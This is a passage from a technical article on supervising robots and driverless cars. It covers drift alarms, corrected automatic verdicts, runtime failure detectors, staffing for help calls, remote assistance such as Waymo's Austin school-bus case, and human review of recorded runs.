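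The method raises no alarm for changes that do little harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave an image model handwritten digits they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzag lines, and set the alarm for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only the shifted digits consistently caused enough errors to set it off, although a person would probably find them the easiest to read.

This caution requires more data. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled examples from before the change left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the old error rate, more than the entire 2-point increase in the delivery example. The uncertainty would be smaller for a policy that seldom fails, but the company would still want several thousand old verdicts. The method also averages all errors since monitoring began. If the failure rate doubles after 50 ordinary weeks, the average is still only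 2.04% a week later. Restarting the test at regular intervals, as CUSUM does after every review, avoids most of this delay.

Some models keep adjusting themselves after deployment, so the old and new error rates belong to different versions. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to these models by comparing each current version's errors with the original's. It also describes a variant that needs no new verdicts because it uses the model's own uncertainty in place of its errors. The variant works only if high uncertainty continues to indicate errors, so it would miss the lobby ban.

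### Correcting automatic verdicts with a few human ones

Software could also judge all 10,000 weekly runs. Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, to judge whether a robot succeeded. These models make mistakes, so the company cannot rely on their judgments alone to estimate how often its robots fail. Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate using a random sample of runs that experts also judge.

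Let $f$ be the software's verdict and $Y$ the expert's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If experts judge $n$ runs and the software alone judges another $N$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The second term, the rectifier, is the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the software's on the same runs. Suppose the software alone checks 9,600 runs and marks 5% as failures. Both the software and the experts check another 400, of which the software marks 20 as failures and the experts mark 8. The rectifier is (8 − 20)/400, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2%.

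On average this estimate is right however poor the software is, because the rectifier removes the bias. It may still vary more from week to week than the experts' verdicts would on their own. If $N$ is large, the method saves labels only when the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the expert verdicts $Y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) < \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, with a simulator in place of the automatic judge and real trials in place of expert verdicts. They repeated 60 real trials in simulation and added up to 700 simulated trials with other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation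 of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. On an easier set of starting positions, where the correlation was about −0.05, it did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a similar test with 20 real trials at a time and 1,000 additional simulations. For one policy, three sets of real trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%. A reference set of 300 real trials gave 65%. For a second policy, the correction reduced the spread between sets from 5.8 to 2.9 points. But chance alone should produce a spread of about 11 points among sets of 20, so the uncorrected spread was already low by luck, and three sets are too few to measure the improvement well.

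Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a version that cannot do worse than real trials alone if engineers know the best setting. It multiplies each automatic score by a weight, which is small when the scores are poor predictors. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic scores and the real ones. With many automatic scores, a correlation of 0.6 removes about 36% of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 about 81%. *X4Val* (2026) applies the idea to a self-driving policy. A cheap score, which compares the planned path with recorded driving, sharpens the estimate of one that requires a full simulation.

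An automatic judge that helps in the laboratory can be useless for a fleet that rarely fails. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, checked GPT-5's verdicts against human labels on 100 real clips, half of them failures. GPT-5 marked 5 of the 50 failures as successes and 17 of the 50 successes as failures. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a specialised judge on 268 attempts by one model of robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the successes judged correctly and the failures judged correctly. The table gives the variance of the estimate with unlimited automatic verdicts, as a percentage of the variance from expert verdicts alone. The figures assume that the specialised judge gets 95.2% of both successes and failures right, and that each judge's error rates stay the same in the delivery fleet.

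| Judge | Half of runs fail, no weight | Half of runs fail, best weight | 2% of runs fail, no weight | 2% of runs fail, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as tested in *OSCAR* | 82% | 67% | 1,150% | 97% |
| Chen's judge | 19% | 18% | 234% | 74% |

Nearly all the fleet's runs are good, so a judge's errors on good runs affect the result most. Even Chen's judge would more than double the variance if used without a weight, but with the best weight it would make 400 expert verdicts as informative as about 540.

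Chen developed this judge and measured its accuracy himself, and the result may not carry over to other robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automatic judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.50. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether parts touch. The judges tended to call an attempt a success when the evidence was unclear.

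The company also has to calculate the rectifier from current expert verdicts. After the lobby ban, an automatic judge with the old instructions would still pass the banned deliveries. A rectifier calculated from this week's verdicts would correct that error if the experts knew the new rule, but one from the month before the ban would not.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows only that failure verdicts have become more common. The next step is to estimate when the increase began. With CUSUM, the last time the sum was at zero is a reasonable estimate. Ackerman and colleagues use a change-point model, which tests a split at every possible time in the record and returns the one with the largest difference between the two sides. Engineers can compare the estimated date with their records of software releases, repairs and new sites, though a gradual installation can make the date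 less clear.

They can then compare failure rates by site, software version, hardware and reviewer. One comparison at a time can mislead. Suppose the company has installed new software first at depots that serve many apartment blocks, and the audit of the last 1,200 runs gives these results:

| | Failures with old software | Failures with new software |
|---|---|---|
| Street doors | 5 of 500 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
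| Apartment blocks | 11 of 100 (11%) | 33 of 300 (11%) |
| All deliveries | 16 of 600 (2.7%) | 36 of 600 (6%) |

The new software looks more than twice as bad overall but is no worse at either kind of delivery, so going back to the old version would not help. The robots need to get better at delivering to apartment blocks.

Small groups can also have high failure rates by chance. If the 1,200 audited runs are spread evenly over 20 depots, each depot has 60. Even if every depot fails 2% of the time, there is almost an even chance that at least one will have 4 or more failures, a rate above 6%. The experts should therefore review a fresh random sample from a suspicious depot before engineers change anything there. Swapping some robots between that depot and another can show whether the hardware or the surroundings are causing the failures. If the failures move with the robots, the hardware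 is the likely cause.

Explanations of individual failures are less dependable than verdicts. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), two people independently labelled 117 simulated robot runs. They agreed on 73.5% of the runs when choosing among seven detailed labels, and agreement was highest when they had only two options. Software does worse. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested four vision-language models on classifying how a run turned out and why, using 200 runs for each of three robot policies. The best result for any policy was about 63%, and the models' averages ranged from 28% to 52%. Some models often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing. For now, people are the better choice for assigning causes, preferably two for each failure.

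A drift alarm may reflect a change in the reviewers' standards rather than in the machine. If the company assigns runs to reviewers at random, a large difference between reviewers' verdicts suggests that their standards differ. But this comparison cannot reveal a change that all the reviewers share, such as new training that makes everyone stricter. To check for a shared change, the company can mix runs from before the alarm with recent ones, hide the dates and earlier verdicts, and have the current reviewers judge them all again.

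Suppose experts originally failed 2% of the old runs and recently failed 4% of the new ones. If the blind review again gives 2% for the old runs and 4% for the new, the machine or its surroundings have probably changed. If it gives 4% for both, the experts' standard has changed.

The old runs now have two verdicts each, so analysts can look at the runs whose verdict changed. If the standard has stayed the same, changes from pass to fail should be about as common as changes from fail to pass. Ten changes to fail and two to pass would be fairly strong evidence of a stricter standard, since chance alone would produce ten or more changes to fail out of twelve only about 2% of the time.

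Reviewers can be right to apply a stricter standard. After the lobby ban, those who use the new rule will also fail old lobby deliveries that were acceptable at the time. The company should have them judge the old runs under both rules to separate the effect of the ban from any other change.

### Late verdicts and rare accidents

A verdict that arrives two weeks after a run delays any alarm based on it by two weeks. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts late verdicts in batches, but the company has to ensure that the verdicts it already has are representative. Suppose experts pass good runs on the same day but send suspected failures to a second reviewer. In a week with 16 failures among 400 audited runs, 12 of those failures might still be awaiting the second review on Friday. The finished verdicts would then include 4 failures in 388 runs, or about 1%, although the true rate was 4%.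 To avoid this, the company can group runs by the date they took place and test each group only when almost all its verdicts are in.

Counting failures is far too slow a way to detect a change in the rate of rare, severe ones. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 100,000 runs and the rate then doubles. Even if experts reviewed all 10,000 runs a week, Wald's test with a 1% false-alarm limit would take more than two years to detect the change, and about 24 people would be injured by then. With 400 audited runs a week, it would take 57 years. Luo and colleagues also say that engineers checking a self-driving system must measure extreme outcomes and test for known kinds of failure, as well as estimate average performance.

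A company therefore has to investigate each severe failure as it happens, without waiting for a statistically significant rise. Waymo's 2026 recall over flooded roads, for example, followed a single event.

Near misses can give an earlier warning because they are more common. If software checked every run and found a near miss in one of every 1,000, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 12,000 runs, or just over a week of service. But some severe failures have no near misses of the kind the software checks for. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus may not brake hard or come close to anyone.

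## Supervising machines while they run

Reviewing a finished run can help engineers prevent later failures, but to save a run, someone has to notice the trouble and act while the machine is still working. A company can assign one person to each machine, have one person watch several, or let the machines work alone until one signals for help. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) calls supervision human-gated if a person decides when to step in, and robot-gated if the machine does.

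### Watching one machine

A person who watches a single machine can step in quickly and does not depend on an automatic alarm, but this is the most expensive arrangement. If each delivery run takes half an hour, watching the example fleet's 10,000 weekly runs takes 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for 125 people.

People also find this work hard to do well because almost nothing happens. With a failure rate of 2%, someone watching one delivery robot would see a failure about once every 25 hours. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that attention fades even in a much busier task. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and report every double step, which happened 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

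People can also over-trust a machine, checking it less because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people three flight-simulator tasks and automated one of them, monitoring engine gauges. Participants had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught 82% of these when the automation's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the problem came from combining constant reliability with other demands on attention.

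A phone can distract a safety driver. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, probably long enough for an attentive driver to react. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before impact. The software relied on her to intervene if it failed. To avoid braking for false alarms, it waited one second after recognising a danger before it acted, and it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

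The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction by her phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video of the drivers. A company can shorten shifts, bring back the second person, or install a camera system that warns drivers when they look away. The 1993 experiment suggests that people stay more alert if they catch faults regularly, which they could do in simulator sessions between shifts.

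### Watching several machines

Having one person watch several machines costs less than assigning a person to each, but that person sees each machine only part of the time. Suppose a person watches ten robots on ten screens, looking at each for three seconds in turn. If a failure becomes irreversible after five seconds, the person will see it in time only if it begins while that robot's screen is in view or in the five seconds before. This window is 8 seconds of every 30, so the person sees about 27% of failures in time. If failures stay correctable for half a minute, the person can see all of them in time. One person can therefore watch several slow robots that stop safely, but not several cars in traffic.

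### How a machine decides to call

A runtime failure detector monitors a run in progress and raises an alarm if the run appears to be failing, without needing labels. Agia's thesis describes Sentinel, a system that runs a fast detector and a slow one side by side.

The fast detector, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8 before planning again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. A policy that is working well mostly keeps to its plan, but one that is about to fail may switch back and forth, for example between passing a post on the left and on the right.

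Two single plans can differ by chance, since either side of the post may be fine. The computer therefore draws many possible plans each time and measures the difference $D$ between the two sets, for instance with maximum mean discrepancy. It adds up these differences over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of times the policy has planned again so far. The detector calls for help when the total exceeds a threshold, which engineers set so that 95% of a sample of successful runs stay below it.

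The total never falls, so a run that ends below the threshold never crossed it. A successful run similar to the sample therefore has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, however many times the detector checks it. The threshold is less reliable if the sample is small. With a sample of ten successful runs, on average one in eleven new successful runs would exceed even the highest total in the sample.

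STAC can miss a robot that is steadily doing the wrong thing, such as standing still or carrying a parcel to the wrong door. To catch these failures, Sentinel's slow detector sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and then outputs "ok" or "failure". In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to knock something over. When the model was given only a single image of a box-closing task instead of video, it classed every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

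In simulated tests where the policies failed mostly by making no progress, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the second detector raised this to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Agia also tested both detectors on ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair. STAC caught eight of the failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm.

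Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, compare each run with the human demonstrations from which the policy learned. Their detector, FLOAT, uses the policy's own network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers. It then matches the images from the run so far to those in each demonstration at the lowest total cost and keeps the closest demonstration:

$$\lambda = \min_n \sum_{i,j} \mu^{(n)}_{ij}\, c\big(e^{(n)}_i, r_j\big).$$

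Here $c$ is the difference between image $i$ of demonstration $n$ and image $j$ of the run, and $\mu^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the weight the matching gives to that pair. FLOAT requests help if $\lambda$ is higher than in most successful runs. Because it compares whole sequences, it can distinguish a brief anomaly from a lasting deviation. But it raised a false alarm when a robot spent a long time grasping a mug and then succeeded, and it detected some subtle early failures late.

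Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT averaged nearly 95% balanced accuracy on four real tasks, over 20% better than STAC without the slower method it is paired with. In a separate comparison with other detectors, FLOAT scored 94.5% at pouring marbles but only 80% at hanging a mug. A company should therefore expect accuracy to differ widely between tasks. The two sets of results also do not quite agree, because even perfect scores on the other two tasks would give an average just under 94%.

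FLOAT and STAC react to problems that have already begun. Liu and colleagues try to predict problems, using a model that generates 200 possible futures for the next ten steps. A second model, trained on the moments just before people took over in earlier runs, classifies whether those futures lead to failure. The robot calls for help only if at least 5 of its last 10 states look likely to fail. If each state had an independent 10% chance of a false flag, this rule would cut the chance of a false call at any moment to about 0.2%. Successive states are similar, so the real benefit is smaller, and the rule delays every call. The method also needs takeovers to learn from, so people watched the robots full time in the first round.

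### How many people the calls require

False alarms largely determine how many staff are needed. In the mug test, FLOAT caught 78% of failures and wrongly flagged 17.5% of successful runs. At those rates, the delivery fleet would make about 1,875 calls a week, only 156 of them for real failures. If each call took three minutes, people would spend about 94 hours a week answering calls instead of 5,000 hours watching the fleet. But FLOAT would miss another 44 failures a week, and no one would be called to help with those.

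The company also needs enough people on duty to answer promptly. Suppose the fleet works 50 hours a week, so that about 38 calls arrive each hour. They bring $a = 1.875$ hours of work per hour. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the way the standard formula for call centres assumes, the chance that a call has to wait when $c$ people are on duty is

$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\,\frac{c}{c-a}}.$$

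| People on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 39% | 62 seconds |
| 4 | 14% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 5% | 3 seconds |

Two people could in theory handle all the calls, but robots would wait 22 minutes on average. Calls also come in clusters, because one rainstorm or power cut can disrupt many machines at once. If calls came twice as often for long enough, the average wait with four people on duty would rise from 12 seconds to about ten minutes. A machine that calls for help must therefore be able to wait safely. ARMADA's queue sends the earliest request to the next free person, but a company whose machines face different dangers might put urgent requests first.

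People who rely on calls may stop looking for trouble themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students doing simulated flight tasks without an automatic aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students whose aid failed to flag those events responded correctly to only 59%, although their instruments showed the events. A company therefore cannot assume that its operators will notice the 44 failures without a call, even if the video is on their screens.

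### What people can still save after a call

After some failures, such as a robot tipping over a cup of marbles, a remote operator cannot simply take over and continue the task. ARMADA therefore finds the latest moment before the alarm when the FLOAT score was at most 20% of its value at the alarm. The robot returns to its position at that moment while someone puts the objects back, and the operator takes over from there. This works in a laboratory, but a delivery robot on a street may have nobody nearby to reset the scene.

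Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot full time. After two rounds of retraining on the collected runs, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's rate had further to fall because rewinding required extra interventions in the first round. Its success rate also rose by an average of 25.9 points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. This suggests that the intervention rate did not fall just because the detector missed more failures, which is a risk with any such measure.

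Waiting for an alarm gives the policy a chance to recover without help, but it can also let the situation get worse. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in 50 simulated scenarios where something had already gone wrong, such as a dropped object. The robot completed the task in 82% of scenarios when a person took control immediately, and in 88% when the policy continued until a monitor raised an alarm and the person then took over.

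The difference is only three scenarios, 44 successes against 41, which could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues call the test an "exploratory reference". They also removed scenarios that other policies almost never recovered from, which makes waiting look safer than it might be in service. The result suggests that a monitored handover need not lower the success rate much when failures develop slowly, but it does not show that waiting is better.

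In tests on 200 scenarios from the same collection, the policy recovered 64.4% of the time without help and 77% of the time when a monitor's alarm made it go back 30 steps and try again. Having a robot undo its last few movements and retry before calling a person may therefore make some calls unnecessary.

### An AI model as the reviewer

A general AI model can also check a robot's work during a run. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to supervise a robot policy called π0.5 on four simulated tasks, including building a tower and folding clothes. The policy proposes actions in short groups, and GPT-6 Astra can approve a group or suggest a correction. Reviewing every group is slow, so FastHarness reviews less often at stages where the policy has a good record.

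For each stage, such as grasping or placing, the software counts the reviewed successes and failures. It calculates a cautious estimate $r$ of the success rate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If $n$ is the number of reviewed outcomes and is at least 2, the interval between reviews, in groups of actions, is

$$I = 1 + \left\lfloor 19\,r^2 \min(6,\ n/2)\right\rfloor.$$

Two successes without a failure give $r = 0.34$ and a review of every third group, while four give $r = 0.51$ and a review of every tenth. Four successes are a short record to rely on, since a policy that fails 30% of the time has a 24% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

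To limit the risk, the software also triggers a review if the scene looks unfamiliar or resembles an earlier error, or if the robot has stopped moving. It picks 3% of decisions at random for review and never allows more than 120 control steps, or 4.8 seconds of movement, without one. After an error, GPT-6 Astra reviews every group until it judges the problem solved.

The number of tokens (pieces of text and image data) that GPT-6 Astra processed fell by an average of 57.2% per task between the first episode and the last five. The average episode shortened from 85.5 to 52.0 minutes, which is still very slow for tasks that allow at most 44 seconds of robot movement. Supervision this slow can work in a simulator, which can wait for the reviewer, but not in a moving car.

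The average success rate was 97.19%, against 80% for a system that reviewed every group. However, Lin and colleagues took the 80% from another team's report, which had only five trials per task, so the comparison does not show that fewer reviews improve results. In one clothes-folding run, GPT-6 Astra made 20 reviews without starting a recovery, and the run failed. If the reviewer regularly approves a certain error, the software counts those approvals as successes and schedules fewer reviews at that stage. Human experts would have to check some of the approved runs to find such errors.

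### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A self-driving car in traffic cannot wait for a remote person to prevent a collision, so its software has to handle emergencies. People help in situations where the car can stop and wait. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California. A student ran into the road from between two cars, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. The software stopped the car. A remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

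According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can accept or reject their advice.

Seven self-driving vehicle companies answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on an investigation that began in February 2026. All seven (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their remote assistants help the vehicles. Tesla said the figures would reveal trade secrets, according to Futurism. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep the figures private because they would show how limited the cars are.

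Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. The assistants therefore had less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they were never idle. That is too little time to drive whole trips remotely, but enough to answer ten questions per ride if each took ten seconds.

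Latency, the delay in the connection, matters more for direct control than for advice. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Averages in the Markey report range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the worst case was 500, at May Mobility. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. The Markey report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

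Tesla was the only one of the seven to describe direct remote control, which it limits to 10 mph and calls a last resort. A low speed reduces how far the car travels during communication delays. With a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, a car would travel 2.7 metres at 10 mph, or 10.7 metres at 40 mph, between an event and the arrival of a command, even if the operator reacted instantly.

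The Markey report also criticises Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. Staff abroad make up half of Waymo's remote-assistance workforce, and they must hold a driving licence where they live but not an American one. Knowing the traffic rules where the car is driving can matter even when an assistant only gives advice, because questions about road signs or school buses are partly about the law.

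The companies replied that bad advice would not cause dangerous driving, because the vehicle would ignore it. Several also said their vehicles are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they lose timely contact with an assistant. The Markey report contrasts the claim about bad advice with what happened to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas.

### The wrong answer in Austin

A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the software update for its school-bus recall. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus was in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

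According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another passenger vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

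The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It expected the inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters each week and that none of the Austin events involved a collision.

The preliminary account does not establish whether the assistant had an American licence or whether a slow connection supplied outdated information, both questions raised in the Markey report. But the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's policy on licences for staff abroad is unlikely to explain the assistant's answer.

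### Designing the exchange between car and assistant

Whatever the NTSB finds, the case raises several design questions, including how the car should word its request. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. A form could ask separately about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arm, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer to each. It could also warn the assistant that the car will move if the answer is "No".

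A request should not suggest its own answer. In the 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted them. A remote assistant who sees "probably not a school bus" above the image might make the same mistake.

The assistant's judgment also depends on the camera view. A still image taken between flashes can make flashing lights look off, and a narrow one can leave out the stop arm. A few seconds of video from several cameras would show the assistant more but take longer to watch. Other traffic can also mislead. Four vehicles had passed the bus in Austin before the assistant answered, and someone who saw only those vehicles might assume that passing was allowed. The preliminary account does not describe what the assistant saw.

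The car also has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and an assistant gives the correct answer 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds become

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times\frac{0.02}{0.98} = 0.048,$$

which is a probability of about 4.5%. A car that simply chose the likelier explanation would drive on. To reject a "No" under that rule, it would have to be at least 98% sure beforehand that the signals were active, and a car that sure would have little reason to ask. The ability to reject advice therefore gives the least protection in the uncertain cases for which cars request it.

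A better rule takes the consequences into account. If passing an active school bus is 500 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.2%. At 4.5%, it should wait or ask someone else. A second "No" from an equally reliable assistant would lower the probability to about 0.1%, but only if the two assistants err independently. If both saw the same unclear image, they could easily make the same mistake, so the second should have a different view of the bus and not know the first assistant's answer.

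Second opinions also add to the queue, so the company would have to reserve them for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm. At a school bus, the safe default is for the car to stay stopped until its own cameras show that the signals are off. This would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus whose driver had forgotten to turn off the lights. Staying stopped is unsafe in some places, such as on a railway crossing, so engineers have to choose a default for each kind of place.

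## Reviewing recorded runs and simulations

A person who reviews a finished run can pause the recording, rewind it and ask a colleague. Reviewers can judge simulated runs in the same way if the simulator is realistic enough for their verdicts to be useful.

### From a recording to a verdict

A reviewer needs to see what the machine did, what was around it and what it was supposed to do. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's raters judged drives for a public dataset of rare driving situations. Their tool shows a 20-second drive with camera images, a map and the labelled position of every road user, and raters can step back and forth through it. Reviewers of delivery robots would also need the customer's instructions to recognise that a robot had gone to the wrong door.

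A written standard tells reviewers which faults matter and how much. The delivery company's standard could have four severity levels:

| Level | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The parcel is at the right door and nothing went wrong | Pass |
| 1 | The robot blocked the pavement for 20 seconds | Pass, with a note |
| 2 | The parcel is damaged or at the wrong door | Failure |
| 3 | The robot hit a person or drove in front of a car | Failure, reported at once |

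Each verdict should list the version of the standard that the reviewer used, so that analysts can tell when a rise in failures comes from a stricter standard.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, rate collisions by likely injury, using the severity classes of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The classes run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries), and a contact reaches S1 if it has at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury or worse. For near misses, *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the time left before two vehicles would collide, and counts a near-crash if this falls to 0.5 seconds or less without contact.

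Reviewers should give their first verdict blind, without knowing whether an alarm flagged the run, which software version was running or what a colleague decided. Knowing how the run ended can also distort a verdict. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient did badly. A review tool can reduce this effect by stopping the recording at the moment of decision and having the reviewer say what the machine should do next.

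If two blind verdicts differ, a more experienced adjudicator watches the run, reads both reviewers' reasons and gives the final verdict. If a company audits 400 runs a week and 8 are failures, a single reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss 0.8 failures and raise about 20 false alarms a week on average. Two such reviewers who err independently would disagree on about 39 runs. If the adjudicator settled all of those correctly, the company would be left with about one false alarm a week and one missed failure about every 12 weeks.

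That takes about 840 viewings instead of 400. Sending only failure verdicts to a second reviewer takes about 446 and removes nearly as many false alarms, but it catches none of the missed failures. Both arrangements would help less in practice, because the two reviewers' errors would not be fully independent. The company should also keep the original verdicts, because it needs them to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

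For each confirmed failure, reviewers look for the earliest error. If a robot drives off a kerb, for example, they check whether the kerb appears on the robot's map of its surroundings. If it doesn't, the robot failed to perceive the kerb; otherwise, the fault lies in planning or control. In the Austin school-bus case of January 2026, the car had stopped correctly and the error came from the assistant's answer. People agree less about detailed causes than about pass or fail, so the form should allow "unknown" as a cause.

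Engineers can test a suspected planning fault by changing the planner and running the situation again. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes restarting a simulation from a point before the failure that leaves the car only its minimum reaction time. If a modified planner avoids the failure, engineers know that better planning could have prevented it. But if the car was already going too fast at the restart point, the crash can look unavoidable even though slowing down earlier would have prevented it.

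### Choosing what to ask reviewers

A company can ask its reviewers for different kinds of judgement, depending on what it wants to know.

| Judgement | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Estimating the failure rate | Does not show how bad a failure was |
| Score | Tracking how good or bad runs are | An average can hide rare disasters |
| Ranking | Choosing between plans for the same situation | The best plan may still be unacceptable |
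| Moment of error | Finding the cause and the place for a correction | Takes longer, and reviewers may choose different moments |

For example, if 99 runs score 9 and one scores 0, the average is 8.9, close to that of a fleet with no serious failures.

Xu and colleagues asked raters for several of these judgements together. Raters watched the whole drive, then marked the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible and the vehicle had begun to respond, and wrote down their reason for choosing it. This works only if the vehicle responded. For failures, such as a car ignoring a danger, reviewers could instead mark when the danger became visible and the last moment the machine could have avoided it.

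### Scoring a planned path

Xu and colleagues turned expert judgements into the Rater Feedback Score to compare driving policies. A policy receives the camera images and the car's recent movement up to the critical moment, then plans the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely this plan matches paths that people have rated.

The rating process starts with a model that generates up to 64 possible paths. Software then reduces these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. A rater picks three, including at least one that is appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

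These deductions are small for serious faults. If the rule is applied literally, a path whose only fault is a collision loses 2 points and scores 8. Raters would have to use their discretion to score it below 6, but the published rule mentions discretion only for paths with several faults.

A new plan is compared with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each path's position at those times is a rectangular box, and a plan inside the box gets that path's full rating. Outside the box, the rating shrinks quickly. If $s$ is the rating, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the rated path along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the limits of the box, the plan gets

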